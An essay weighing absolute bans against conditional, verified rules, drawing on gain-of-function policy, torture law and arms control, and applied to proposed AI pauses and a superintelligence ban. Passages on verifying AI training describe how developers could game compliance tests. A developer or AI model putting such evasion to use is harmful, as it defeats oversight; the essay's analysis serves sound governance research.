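# Whether unreliable compliance calls for a ban, a checked rule or no rule, and how far monitoring of AI training can be trusted

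## The argument from unreliable compliance and the terms it needs

A conditional rule allows a dangerous activity as long as people keep to stated precautions or limits. For example, a laboratory may handle a lethal virus if its staff wear sealed suits, and a state may run nuclear reactors if it keeps the fuel out of weapons. An absolute prohibition forbids the activity whatever precautions anyone takes. The argument from unreliable compliance is that a prohibition should replace the conditional rule because nobody can count on people to take the precautions, so the conditions protect nobody. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence, where companies and researchers are debating an agreement to stop or limit the training of the most powerful models.

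In June 2021, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a blunt version of this argument about gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous in the laboratory to study what it might become. Governments allowed this research under special oversight. Mowshowitz granted that strong enough precautions might in principle justify the work, by which he meant something like a laboratory in Antarctica, with a quarantine of a year or more for anyone leaving the area. But he had "zero faith" that laboratories would follow even reasonable precautions, including the laboratories that said they were following them, so he concluded, "Either you ban this, or you don't."

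He also worried that some researchers would treat a conditional rule as permission to do the work without even claiming to take the precautions. Licensing the work could make it seem more acceptable to people who never applied for a licence, and better inspection of the licensed laboratories would not prevent that.

One commenter proposed a "1984 style solution" of live-streaming the research so that anyone could check whether staff were following procedure, though a laboratory could still hide work by doing it in a room without a camera. Another commenter wanted to measure the problem. Investigators could film the hazard area and its doors and count the breaches. They could also release a harmless contagious virus inside and see how often it got out, or coat gloves with a chemical that blackens skin to show who took them off incorrectly. These tests would give a compliance rate, which is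 the share of regulated parties, or of regulated acts, that follow a rule. Mowshowitz's argument depends on that rate being low, but he gave no figure for it.

One objection to Mowshowitz is that people who ignore precautions may ignore a ban too. A laboratory that will lie about its air filters may well lie about its viruses. Unreliable compliance therefore supports a ban only if people break bans less often than conditions, outsiders notice a broken ban more easily, or less harm follows when a ban fails. Each of these has some merit. A laboratory that has stopped the work can't have an accident while doing it, so a ban prevents such accidents at every laboratory that obeys. It does much less about a laboratory that meant to deceive from the start, and it may leave only those laboratories doing the work.

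### One premise, three conclusions

Mowshowitz himself made the link to AI, asking how anyone could hope to ban dangerous AI research after failing at what he considered a much easier problem. In the AI debate, his premise of noncompliance now supports three incompatible policies.

He concluded that a ban was the answer for viruses. By the same reasoning, if developers will cut corners on any safety condition, the training should be forbidden. Some writers would make the ban permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the view that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability, which implies an agreement with no provision for lifting the restriction.

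Other people conclude that there should be no rule, because a rival, usually one abroad, would not stop and the rule would restrain only those who obey it. Fortune (2026) described a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses part of this reasoning against a ban but still supports conditional rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The same essay calls for slower progress. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they do.

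The remaining conclusion is that compliance should be checked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. OpenAI researchers and others who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 want a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They see distrust as the reason to build tools for checking compliance.

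The strength of the premise depends partly on whether a rival's refusal can be taken for granted. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it cannot. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responded to Amodei's view that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable". He proposed that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Work would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. Under this plan, the United States would use negotiations to find out whether China is willing to comply, and would set its policy accordingly.

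### Why parties break rules

"They will not comply" also runs together several different failings, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Some parties break rules through inability or carelessness. For example, a technician removes a glove badly, or an old sterilising machine no longer reaches the required temperature. Heavy penalties do little here because nobody chose the breach, and they can teach staff to hide mistakes. A commenter in 2021 made this point from experience in programming, where good practice after a disaster is to ask why the system let one person's error do so much damage. Better equipment, simpler procedures and wide safety margins suit this kind of failure, as does a ban, at least for parties willing to obey it.

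Others have a motive to cheat. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly from an AI pause "enormous", because whoever carries on while the others stop could take the lead. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race together, but each would do best by racing while the other slows, and worst by slowing while the other races. Each then does better by racing, whatever it expects of the other, so both race even though both would prefer to slow down together. Training courses will not remove that incentive. A remedy has to make the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, outweigh what a cheat could hope to gain, and a ban with no means of detection cannot do that.

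Another failing is self-serving reading of exceptions, where a party persuades itself, or merely asserts, that the rule permits what it wants to do. Finke gives an example from arms control. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a state withdraw over extraordinary events. North Korea announced that it was withdrawing, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Ben Harack of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a related problem in *AI Verification* (2026), where a developer that knows in detail which tests it will face can prepare computations that pass them while defeating their purpose. Self-serving reading calls for fewer exceptions, or for someone other than the beneficiary to decide what an exception covers. It is probably the failing that most favours an absolute prohibition, which has no exceptions to stretch, although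 parties can also stretch the definition of what is banned.

### Verification, monitors and enforcement

Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping an agreed rule. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, adds that an ideal scheme would also keep both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack contrasts parents, who can usually tell whether a child has brushed their teeth however hard the child tries to fool them, with those checking a nuclear-armed state, whose information may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately misleading. He thinks checking AI looks more like the nuclear case. Anthropic distinguishes verification from the lower standard of detection, and considers even detection much more challenging for AI than for other technologies.

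A monitor is any person, institution, device or program that produces evidence about compliance. Cameras and electricity meters are monitors, and so is a chip that issues an attestation, a signed statement about what the chip is running, which others can check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses two narrower terms, "verification authority" and "inspectors". The authority could be a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries, and the inspectors work for it. Monitors can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, signaling a violation when none has occurred.

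A live stream can show whether people in a virus laboratory are wearing their suits, but in a data centre it would show only cabinets and cables. According to the Oxford Martin group, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Monitoring AI work therefore has to rely on something other than plain observation.

Enforcement is what the other parties do to a violator they have caught. Finke considers sanctions, an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, and a more ambitious scheme in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. He then assumes that no such keys exist, in which case a great power would keep its word mainly to protect its reputation.

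Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that may agree to pause frontier AI, where monitoring is costly and either country could advance in secret. Cooperation can last only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. This condition can stop holding because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, so its precision deserves little trust, but the mechanism seems sound. Monitoring that is good enough when countries sign may be inadequate two years later.

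### Why the checking centres on large training runs

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. For leading models, it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages. Pretraining yields a raw model that is good at predicting text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

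Compute is processing power, counted in chips, chip-hours or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is a number of operations or chips above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations, and the United States' AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10^26, as Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so ten thousand of them would need about a month to reach 10^25.

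*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) uses a threshold to identify models that need further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and the results inform what precautions are appropriate. Finke uses a threshold as a ceiling that no signatory may exceed, and that the signatories raise in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Both are conditional rules, although a developer that wants to train above Finke's ceiling will experience it as a ban.

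Most proposals for checking focus on large training runs because they need so much specialised hardware. Research ideas and inference are harder to check, since an idea can be worked out on a whiteboard and inference runs in many places at once. Few companies can make the hardware for a frontier training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. With so few suppliers, a monitor could feasibly track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, a data centre whose owner has reported it and its chips to the monitor. Of the eight detailed proposals they compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of where chips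 are.

Training is still hard to police. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. Compute has also become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that this link has been weakening as developers rely more on other methods, such as synthetic data and further training in reasoning, whose compute the rules often don't count. Finke accepts that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap on compute.

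One alternative is to limit a measured result. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This is a conditional rule, and a monitor would have to check both the loss and the milestone. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so a limit on loss alone would leave out much of what developers now do to improve their models.

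The regulated party may be a company or a state. The Oxford Martin group observes that companies want their rivals to face the same rules, and that governments may refuse to restrain their own companies unless they can see other governments doing the same. Finke assumes a treaty between the NATO members and China. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Under an agreement of that kind, states answer to each other and companies answer to states, and compliance can fail at either level. A careless company may break a treaty that its government means to keep. A government that wants its companies to win may also choose not to inspect them closely. In that case, the domestic inspector is a poor monitor for the treaty, despite being the natural one for a national law.

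## The case for an absolute prohibition

Philosophers and lawyers have worked out the argument from unreliable compliance most fully in the debate over torture. Many people in that debate can imagine a case where torture would be right, but they disagree about whether to trust any government with a law that allows torture in such cases.

### Torture in principle and in law

In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2008) opposes torture but begins by rejecting the view that morality forbids it in every possible case. Few people believe this about killing, and he sees no good reason to treat torture differently. An absolute moral rule also needs a line between torture and lesser cruelty. He doubts that anyone can explain why pain just above the line could never be justified if pain just below it sometimes could.

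McMahan then considers the familiar example of a captured terrorist who has hidden a nuclear bomb in a city and won't reveal where it is. He thinks torturing the terrorist would be permissible. People usually defend this by calling torture the lesser evil, but the same reasoning might favour torturing the terrorist's small child if that worked faster. He prefers an explanation that resembles self-defence. The terrorist has made it unavoidable that someone will suffer, so justice allows the suffering to fall on him rather than on the child, who has done nothing to bring it about.

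McMahan treats the law as a separate question. He writes that if we could expect full compliance, the law should permit torture on the rare occasions when it is justified. But officials considering torture judge their own case. Those with unjust aims tend to believe their aims are just, and even those with good aims will be tempted to find a justification that isn't there. Spelling out the conditions precisely wouldn't help much, because states would shield their own torturers and nobody can effectively punish a powerful state. He adds that torture has been very common in history and that the proportion of justified cases has been "almost negligible". He concludes that the law must forbid torture without exception, because any legal permission, however narrow, would make torture easier for governments and so lead to more human rights violations overall.

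McMahan accepts that obeying an absolute ban on torture may sometimes leave innocent people less safe, and compares the law to a ban on handguns. A handgun ban would occasionally leave someone defenceless against an armed criminal, but people would face armed criminals less often. He also argues that a government that thinks itself unusually trustworthy cannot keep an exception for itself. He compares an America that tortured while urging others not to with someone who preaches vegetarianism while eating a steak.

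This is close to rule utilitarianism, the view that we should judge a rule by what happens when people generally live under it, rather than judge each act by its own results. Suppose an exception to the ban leads to extra acts of torture, and one in fifty of them is justified. A rule utilitarian would accept the exception only if that one act did more good than the other forty-nine did harm. McMahan gives a reason to expect that even fewer would be justified. He thinks people would torture in a real ticking-bomb case even if it were illegal, so legal permission would make a difference mostly in lesser cases, where torture is usually wrong.

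The argument depends heavily on that claim, which doesn't apply to most regulated activities. A vaccine laboratory or an AI company that intends to obey the law will stop its work when the law requires it, even if the work would have been safe and useful. A ban therefore has a bigger downside in those fields than McMahan thinks it has in interrogation.

In *Torture and Positive Law*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004) argues that weakening the ban on torture could damage much more than the law on torture. He calls the ban a "legal archetype", a rule that stands for a wider commitment, in this case to keeping law apart from brutality. Waldron discusses a proposal by the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz to let judges issue warrants for non-lethal torture, such as a sterilised needle under the fingernails. If the law authorised this, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with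 a beating in a police cell.

Waldron is also suspicious of attempts to define torture exactly, because they give officials "something to game". His main example is a memorandum that Jay Bybee, then a senior lawyer in the US Justice Department, signed in August 2002. It reserved the word "torture" for pain comparable to that of organ failure or death, so that most painful interrogations would fall outside the ban.

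The Bybee memorandum is good evidence for distrusting officials, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks an absolute ban is the remedy. International law already prohibited torture without exception in 2002, so the administration's lawyers narrowed the definition of torture instead of broadening an exception. McMahan's practical demands would make this kind of evasion harder. He wants governments to show outsiders that they don't train interrogators in torture or let them have equipment for it, and to punish those who torture even if a superior approved. Outsiders can check for training courses or equipment without deciding how much pain counts as severe.

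### Regulating torture like other force

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, reached the opposite conclusion in "Should Coercive Interrogation Be Legal?" (2006). Governments already do terrible things under legal rules, such as shooting suspects and imprisoning people for decades. When officials abuse these powers, the usual response is to limit the permitted methods, train the people who use them, require authorisation and punish abuse. Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to treat coercive interrogation differently. They consider the fear that a narrow permission will spread speculative, since allowing the police to use deadly force has not led to unlimited shooting.

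They also criticise the compromise of banning coercive interrogation while expecting officials to break the law in an emergency and be forgiven afterwards. This criticism partly applies to McMahan. He reassures readers that a ban wouldn't lead to a city's destruction because officials would torture anyway, yet he wants those officials punished harshly. If the threat of punishment is credible, it might also deter officials from torturing in the rare case where torture is justified.

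The comparison with police shootings does, however, support McMahan's argument in one respect. A shooting usually leaves a body, and often witnesses, but interrogators work in closed rooms on people the state controls. McMahan notes that democracies have often used "clean" torture, which leaves no marks. A conditional rule works better when outsiders can see what happened and punish the people responsible. McMahan himself says that a law with exceptions might be practicable if we could state the conditions precisely and enforce them effectively. His argument for a ban is therefore much weaker where inspection is effective.

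### Gain-of-function research

American policy on gain-of-function research, which Mowshowitz complains about, has moved unevenly from conditions towards a ban. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for urgent work. The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later allowed ten of them to go ahead.

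In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with a review framework. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would weigh a project's risks and benefits before the department paid for it. But the panel reviewed only projects that a funding agency referred to it, and received just a handful in the following years. The framework covered work "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department for giving no standard for interpreting that phrase.

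The best-known dispute about evasion concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed part of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 the NIH told EcoHealth that its plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses appeared to fall under the pause. EcoHealth disagreed, partly on the grounds that nobody had shown that the original virus infected people. The NIH accepted that the pause didn't apply, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

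In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. Senator Rand Paul accused the NIH of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that made the grant, denied this, relying on the government's narrower definition. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that the answer depended on the definition, and that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in the generic sense.

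EcoHealth's late report, if it was late, is the sort of breach that made Mowshowitz give up on conditions. But the argument over definitions arose under the pause, which was the strictest rule in force that decade. EcoHealth could continue its work openly if it persuaded the NIH, which was already funding the work, that the pause didn't cover it.

A May 2024 policy widened the range of pathogens and experiments under review, and gave researchers and their institutions the job of first identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed a stricter executive order, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States until a new policy was ready. Violators could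 lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, which did not arrive until 2026.

Even the 2025 order was narrower than the ban Mowshowitz wanted. It applied only to federal funding, so privately funded laboratories could continue, and within the United States it suspended that funding rather than ending it permanently. It covered research that makes an infectious agent more harmful or more transmissible and that could lead to any of several listed outcomes. A narrower definition had previously let contested experiments through, but some microbiologists objected that this one could stop routine work. Officials still had to decide which research met the definition, although they no longer had to judge whether a laboratory's precautions were good enough.

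### Prohibiting superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the non-profit Control AI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urged them to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot". His earlier essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), rests on the claim that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

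The campaign also draws on distrust of companies. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti discussed the AI industry's lobbying and comparisons with the regulation of tobacco, whose makers spent decades playing down harm they knew about. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis. It calls on Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. Some supporters add that a ban would be easier to verify than a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty.

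The appeal to shared interest works only for governments that expect to lose control of a superintelligence. A government that expects to control its own has a strong reason to build one first. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump, who now uses "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general, told the United Nations in September that whoever wins it "wins". Miotti would have to change that belief before relying on shared interest.

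Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. It defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance and those that could easily be modified to do so.

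The bill would also ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the abilities to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions.

The bill sets a conditional rule for other advanced systems. It would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more, the threshold the European Union uses for much lighter duties. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, as Stan describes it, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

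Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". A federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found and work with the State Department on international agreements to ban it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

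The sponsors of a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence appeal to both broken promises and the scale of the danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a press release from Sanders's office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and alleges that none has taken meaningful steps to back up its pledge. Casar told reporters that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Sanders warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

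### Objections to the bill

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the proposal the day its sponsors announced it. He thinks its permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thinks the proposal is naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, which would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". An AI can outdo specialists at mathematics and still make mistakes that a child would not, so whether it beats humans in "most domains" depends on who chooses the domains.

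Marcus prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after they had shown a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes that this gives companies a high standard to aim for, whereas only an act of Congress could undo the ban.

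Aguirre's wording addresses much of McMahan's worry about exceptions, because the developer no longer judges its own case. It could also be nearly as strict as a ban in practice, because nobody may build a superintelligence if nobody can yet show that it would stay under control. The practical difference is who could lift the restriction. Someone who trusts the independent authority will probably prefer Aguirre's version, while someone who expects the industry to capture that authority has a reason to leave the decision with Congress.

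Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objected that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the listed precursor characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their announcement of the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen added that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

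Schlangen seems to be right about the wording. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but the precursor clause as Schlangen quotes it has no exception for useful products. Better drafting could narrow the clause. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. That bill would also need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the existing bill uses once without defining.

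Better drafting would not remove all of the difficulty. A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds one, so legislators must forbid earlier abilities, which already have commercial uses. McMahan and Waldron could urge governments to stay well clear of anything resembling torture because they saw little value in conduct that comes close to it. An AI company working close to the legal limit may be selling a coding assistant, and it has honest as well as dishonest reasons to ask exactly where the limit is. It would also be hard to justify 20-year prison sentences under a definition left vague to stop people from gaming it.

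### Distrust and the size of the harm

Imagining perfect compliance helps separate the two grounds for a ban. McMahan's case for an absolute law would disappear, as he says. Mowshowitz's case would mostly disappear too, since he granted that strong enough precautions might justify the virus research. Miotti's would remain largely intact, because he is concerned about a technology that nobody can control. A developer could follow every known precaution and still lose control of it.

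Let *c* be the compliance rate, *q* the chance of disaster when a developer takes the required precautions, and *r* the chance when it doesn't. The overall chance of disaster for a typical developer is then *cq* + (1 − *c*)*r*. Suppose that 80 percent of developers comply, and that the risk is 1 percent with precautions and 10 percent without them. The overall risk is 2.8 percent, and inspection that secured full compliance would reduce it to 1 percent. Now suppose that nobody knows which precautions work, so the risk is 10 percent either way. Inspectors could then raise compliance from 80 to 100 percent, and the overall risk would still be 10 percent.

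The numbers are invented, but they show what people on each side would have to establish. Distrust concerns *c*, which better inspection or tougher penalties can improve. The case for banning superintelligence depends more on *q* and the size of the harm. Many people would accept a 1 percent risk of an ordinary industrial accident for a large enough benefit, but far fewer would accept the same risk of human extinction, after which nobody could tighten the rules and try again.

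The Sanders-Casar bill divides roughly this way. Distrust of companies explains the charters and approvals, which would be pointless if conditions never worked, but it doesn't explain why the ban on superintelligence should be permanent. To justify that, the sponsors must also claim either that no precautions will ever be good enough or that the harm would be too great to risk relying on them. If researchers learned to control such systems and could prove it to outsiders, most of the remaining case for the ban would rest on distrust of whoever checked the proof.

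## The case for having no rule

Some critics of bans say that a rule the worst actors will break is worse than no rule, because the rule itself does harm.

Opponents of a rule make four arguments. A rule restrains only the honest, who then lose ground to everyone else. It leads people to stop guarding against a danger they wrongly think the law has removed. It costs money and restricts liberty even if it fails. It also pushes the activity out of sight, where accidents are harder to prevent. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, for example, many people kept drinking but bought from bootleggers, whose liquor was sometimes poisonous.

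One reply is that a rule can do a lot of good without full compliance. People break the laws against theft every day, yet there would be far more theft without them. Suppose that ten laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. If a ban stopped eight of the laboratories, the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The two violators would each have to become almost five times as dangerous before the ban increased the overall risk.

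The comparison with theft is less helpful when the parties are rivals. A country that gives up a weapon may become easier to attack if its enemy keeps the same weapon, whereas a shopkeeper doesn't become easier to rob by refraining from theft. The argument about restraining the honest is therefore strongest in arms control.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails whenever it is needed. The hostility that makes two states fear each other's weapons also stops them from agreeing to any limit that matters. Once they become friendly, they can agree easily but have little need to. Britain and France, for example, both have nuclear weapons, but neither needs a treaty to feel safe from the other. Gray therefore called arms control "either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, 2020).

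Gray's evidence came from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and from the nuclear talks that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. American officials hoped the talks would move Soviet forces towards what they considered a stable balance. According to Payne, a former Pentagon official who admired Gray, this effort largely failed until relations improved with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had little to do with the talks.

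Gray had already attacked the theory that the Soviet Union was mainly reacting to American weapons and would stop building if the United States did. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, took a similar view in 1979, saying of the Soviets that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". If China behaved the same way over AI, the American pause that Lifland proposes, partly to signal seriousness, would achieve little by itself.

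The paradox is hard to test because Gray's supporters can say that the parties to a successful treaty were friendly enough not to need it, and can blame hostility when a treaty fails. A fair test would have to measure hostility independently of the treaty's outcome. Many pairs of states also fall between friends and committed enemies. They compete, but both fear accidents or a war that neither wants. Brown later said that political relations drove arms control "much more than the other way around", which allows for some influence in the other direction.

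"Unimportant" also seems too strong, because states that no longer expect to fight may still be paying for weapons they don't need. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, an article from 1990, cites an estimate by the defence analyst William Kaufmann that sweeping new agreements could nearly halve the American defence budget by 2000. The savings over ten years might have been well over half a trillion dollars. But the article links this opportunity to a reduced fear of Soviet surprise attack. That supports Gray's view that better relations come first, though the estimated savings contradict his view that the resulting agreements hardly matter. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, points out that arms control also includes verification and exchanges of information. Hostile states may want these even if they can't agree on any cuts.

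If Gray was right, arms control is futile, though not necessarily harmful. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that Payne co-founded, goes further, arguing that for a century the United States has expected other parties to "righteously adhere" to agreements, and that the results have repeatedly put it at a disadvantage.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is probably the critics' best historical example. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972. Under its terms, a country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

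President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, before the convention existed. William Safire, who wrote speeches for Nixon, recalled in *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored* asking him why. Nixon replied that the United States would never use the germs, and added, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." By some accounts, he privately called the convention a "jackass treaty".

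The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, whereas earlier talks had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. That year, the Soviet leadership issued a top-secret order that gave priority to military biotechnology and created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that would develop weapons.

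The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. It therefore signed a treaty that it was already planning to break, although popular accounts often say that the expansion began just after the signing. The programme then grew enormously. Zilinskas calls it "by far the world's largest and most sophisticated" and says that it violated international law for more than 20 years. It included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The Congressional Research Service, in *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002), judged its capabilities far greater than those of any other known programme.

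The convention fits both halves of Gray's paradox. It was unimportant to the United States, which had already given up the weapons, and it could not restrain the Soviet Union, which wanted them.

Suspicion of American cheating helped the programme's supporters. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering and found that weapons were the way to get it. Some defence ministry officials thought biological weapons were useless for a country with so many nuclear ones. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, probably won them over by claiming that the United States had secretly moved its own work to companies and universities. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories much the same thing. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to a history by Zilinskas and Milton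 Leitenberg, the Soviets appear to have increased anthrax production because they falsely believed that the Americans were making it too.

Inspections might have made that belief harder to sustain, but only if they were thorough. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister led a small team around former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth and may not have passed it on, and inspections can do little to reassure officials whose own agencies want them to stay frightened.

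The Americans had not been fully honest either. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, against Nixon's orders. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, suggests that such revelations helped motivate the Soviet programme. The revelations may have helped keep it going, but they came too late to explain why it expanded.

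All this shows that an unchecked treaty can fail completely, but it is weaker evidence that the treaty was worse than having none. The United States, which complied, gave up very little under the convention, since it had already abandoned its biological weapons for its own reasons and relied on nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union had decided to expand its programme before it signed, so the expansion would probably have gone ahead without a treaty.

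A more plausible charge is that the convention gave false assurance. Outsiders did not learn the full size of the programme until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. But to show that the convention made governments complacent, a critic would need evidence that they cut vaccine research or intelligence work because they believed it was working. Nixon, at least, seems to have had no faith in it. If governments did make such cuts, the remedy might simply be to say openly that nobody was checking compliance.

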